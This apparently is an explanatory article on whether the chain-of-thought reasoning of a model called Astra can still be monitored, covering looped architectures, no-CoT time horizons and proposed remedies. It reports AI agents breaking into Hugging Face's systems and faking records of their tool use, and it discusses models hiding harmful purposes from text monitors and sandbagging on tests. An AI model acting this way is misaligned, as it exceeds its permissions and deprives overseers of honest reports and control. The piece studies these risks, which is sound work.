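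Greenblatt was one of the outside investigators of a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had also faked some records of their own tool use. Greenblatt thinks that agents capable of long hidden reasoning could have used such fakes to build a consistent false account without leaving any trace of the plan in their text.

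*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay that collects many of these reactions, argues that greater capability can't explain the whole decline. By its estimate, a model as capable as Astra would be expected to have a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes on competition maths, far below the AI Security Institute's estimate of 30.9 minutes, which may be inflated. The essay lists other possible causes, including recurrent depth, accidental pressure on the reasoning, and training data that teaches models that AI companies read their chains of thought. It also says that OpenAI's own explanation, greater capability, would be the worst news, because a company can reverse a design decision but will not give up capability.

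The essay also disputes OpenAI's suggestion in the system card that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning, since Astra could not hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. The essay compares the model to someone who plots a revolution in a notebook that the secret police will read. The plotter can still write down train times and the price of eggs, and keep the incriminating part in mind. A model could likewise write out the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and leave its purpose unstated, which would let it manage tasks well beyond its no-CoT horizon. OpenAI's test with secret maths problems does not cover this case, because every written step in that test revealed what the model was doing.

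### The case that the alarm was excessive

Defenders of Astra's design say that a little looping poses no new problem for monitors. A researcher who posts as xuan compared it to stacking more layers, which developers have done for years without anyone calling it hidden reasoning. She would have worried if Astra ran something like 100 forward passes before each token, but thought this unlikely because such models are hard to train. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the first report very bad if true. After Pachocki gave the figure for depth, Larsen called it great news, but still urged companies not to go further in this direction.

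Raschka doubts that looping explains the shorter reasoning. According to 机器之心's summary, he argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, uses 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable.

This is a good explanation for the shorter text and fits OpenAI's finding that most of the gap in monitorability comes from length. But it does not explain why Astra controls its reasoning so much better than Sol at the same length, or why a monitor in some tests still missed more with Astra than with Sol when both wrote the same amount.

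The most direct way to measure the effect of looping would be to compare two models that differ only in the loops, but nobody has published such a comparison for Astra. The November study gives some support to each side: architecture can increase hidden ability, as the critics say, but so can better pretraining, which would have made Astra harder to monitor even without a new design.

### Incentives to write less

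Written reasoning is slow and expensive because the model must produce it one token at a time. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, the model that reasoned in vectors used about a third as many tokens on school maths as the one that reasoned in words. Hashim explains that recurrent depth is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

A company could also save money by rewarding shorter reasoning. But according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, if training pushes the text to be shorter, tidier or more consistent in style, the text may stop reflecting how the model reasons. Astra already writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute's testers could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but more of its phrases were unclear.

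*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes another pressure, largely unrelated to cost. OpenAI avoids supervising its models' reasoning so that they have no incentive to disguise it. But models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from what they supervise.

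Some incentives favor keeping reasoning in text. Training on vectors that depend on one another is slower than training on written text, because the model has to compute the vectors in order but can process finished text in parallel. Carroll expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, who will not want to deploy very capable models that they cannot check. *Astra is hard to monitor* agrees that readable reasoning is useful to the company that has it, but argues that much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so companies will tend to sacrifice too much readability unless they have a shared rule.

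### Proposed remedies

Reporting opaque serial depth would reveal most of the designs in the table above, because invented symbols, vectors and loops all lengthen the path between readable points. However, the calculated bounds are rough. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind's program gave a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter one. The smaller model is a mixture of experts, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues found in March that such models generally had lower bounds than dense ones.

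A limit on depth would also miss changes that come from training. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra would pass a fairly strict limit, yet its measured no-CoT horizon was nearly nine times Sol's. Developers therefore also need to track what models can do without writing out their reasoning. draganover asks all frontier laboratories to publish how their models' no-CoT time horizons relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI has also promised to report controllability in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

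The UK's AI Security Institute now tracks several such properties when it tests models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A model that can underperform without detection could also hide from these tests how well it can reason without a chain of thought.

Monitors that read activations would not depend on what a model writes. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals and combine them with monitors that read text. The results from decoding filler in DeepSeek V3 and from tests on DiffusionGemma are encouraging, but both relied on the models representing their steps in directions close to ordinary words. Long training in a design that feeds vectors back might weaken that connection, and the methods would then need to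 improve just as the text became less informative.

Training might also restore some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes an extra stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage uses no labels or monitor, which avoids training the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative through compression in one, training against a monitor in another and fine-tuning on synthetic documents in the third. The method may help with reasoning that a model could write out but does not. It would not reduce the model's ability to reason without text, and a chain of thought can predict an output well without revealing the motive behind it.

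All of these measures depend on companies disclosing what they find. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the paper asked developers to report this kind of change. After the dispute, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to set up an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications, and Dean Ball called for laws that would let independent experts examine companies' designs. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations, but it does not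 say what the limit is.
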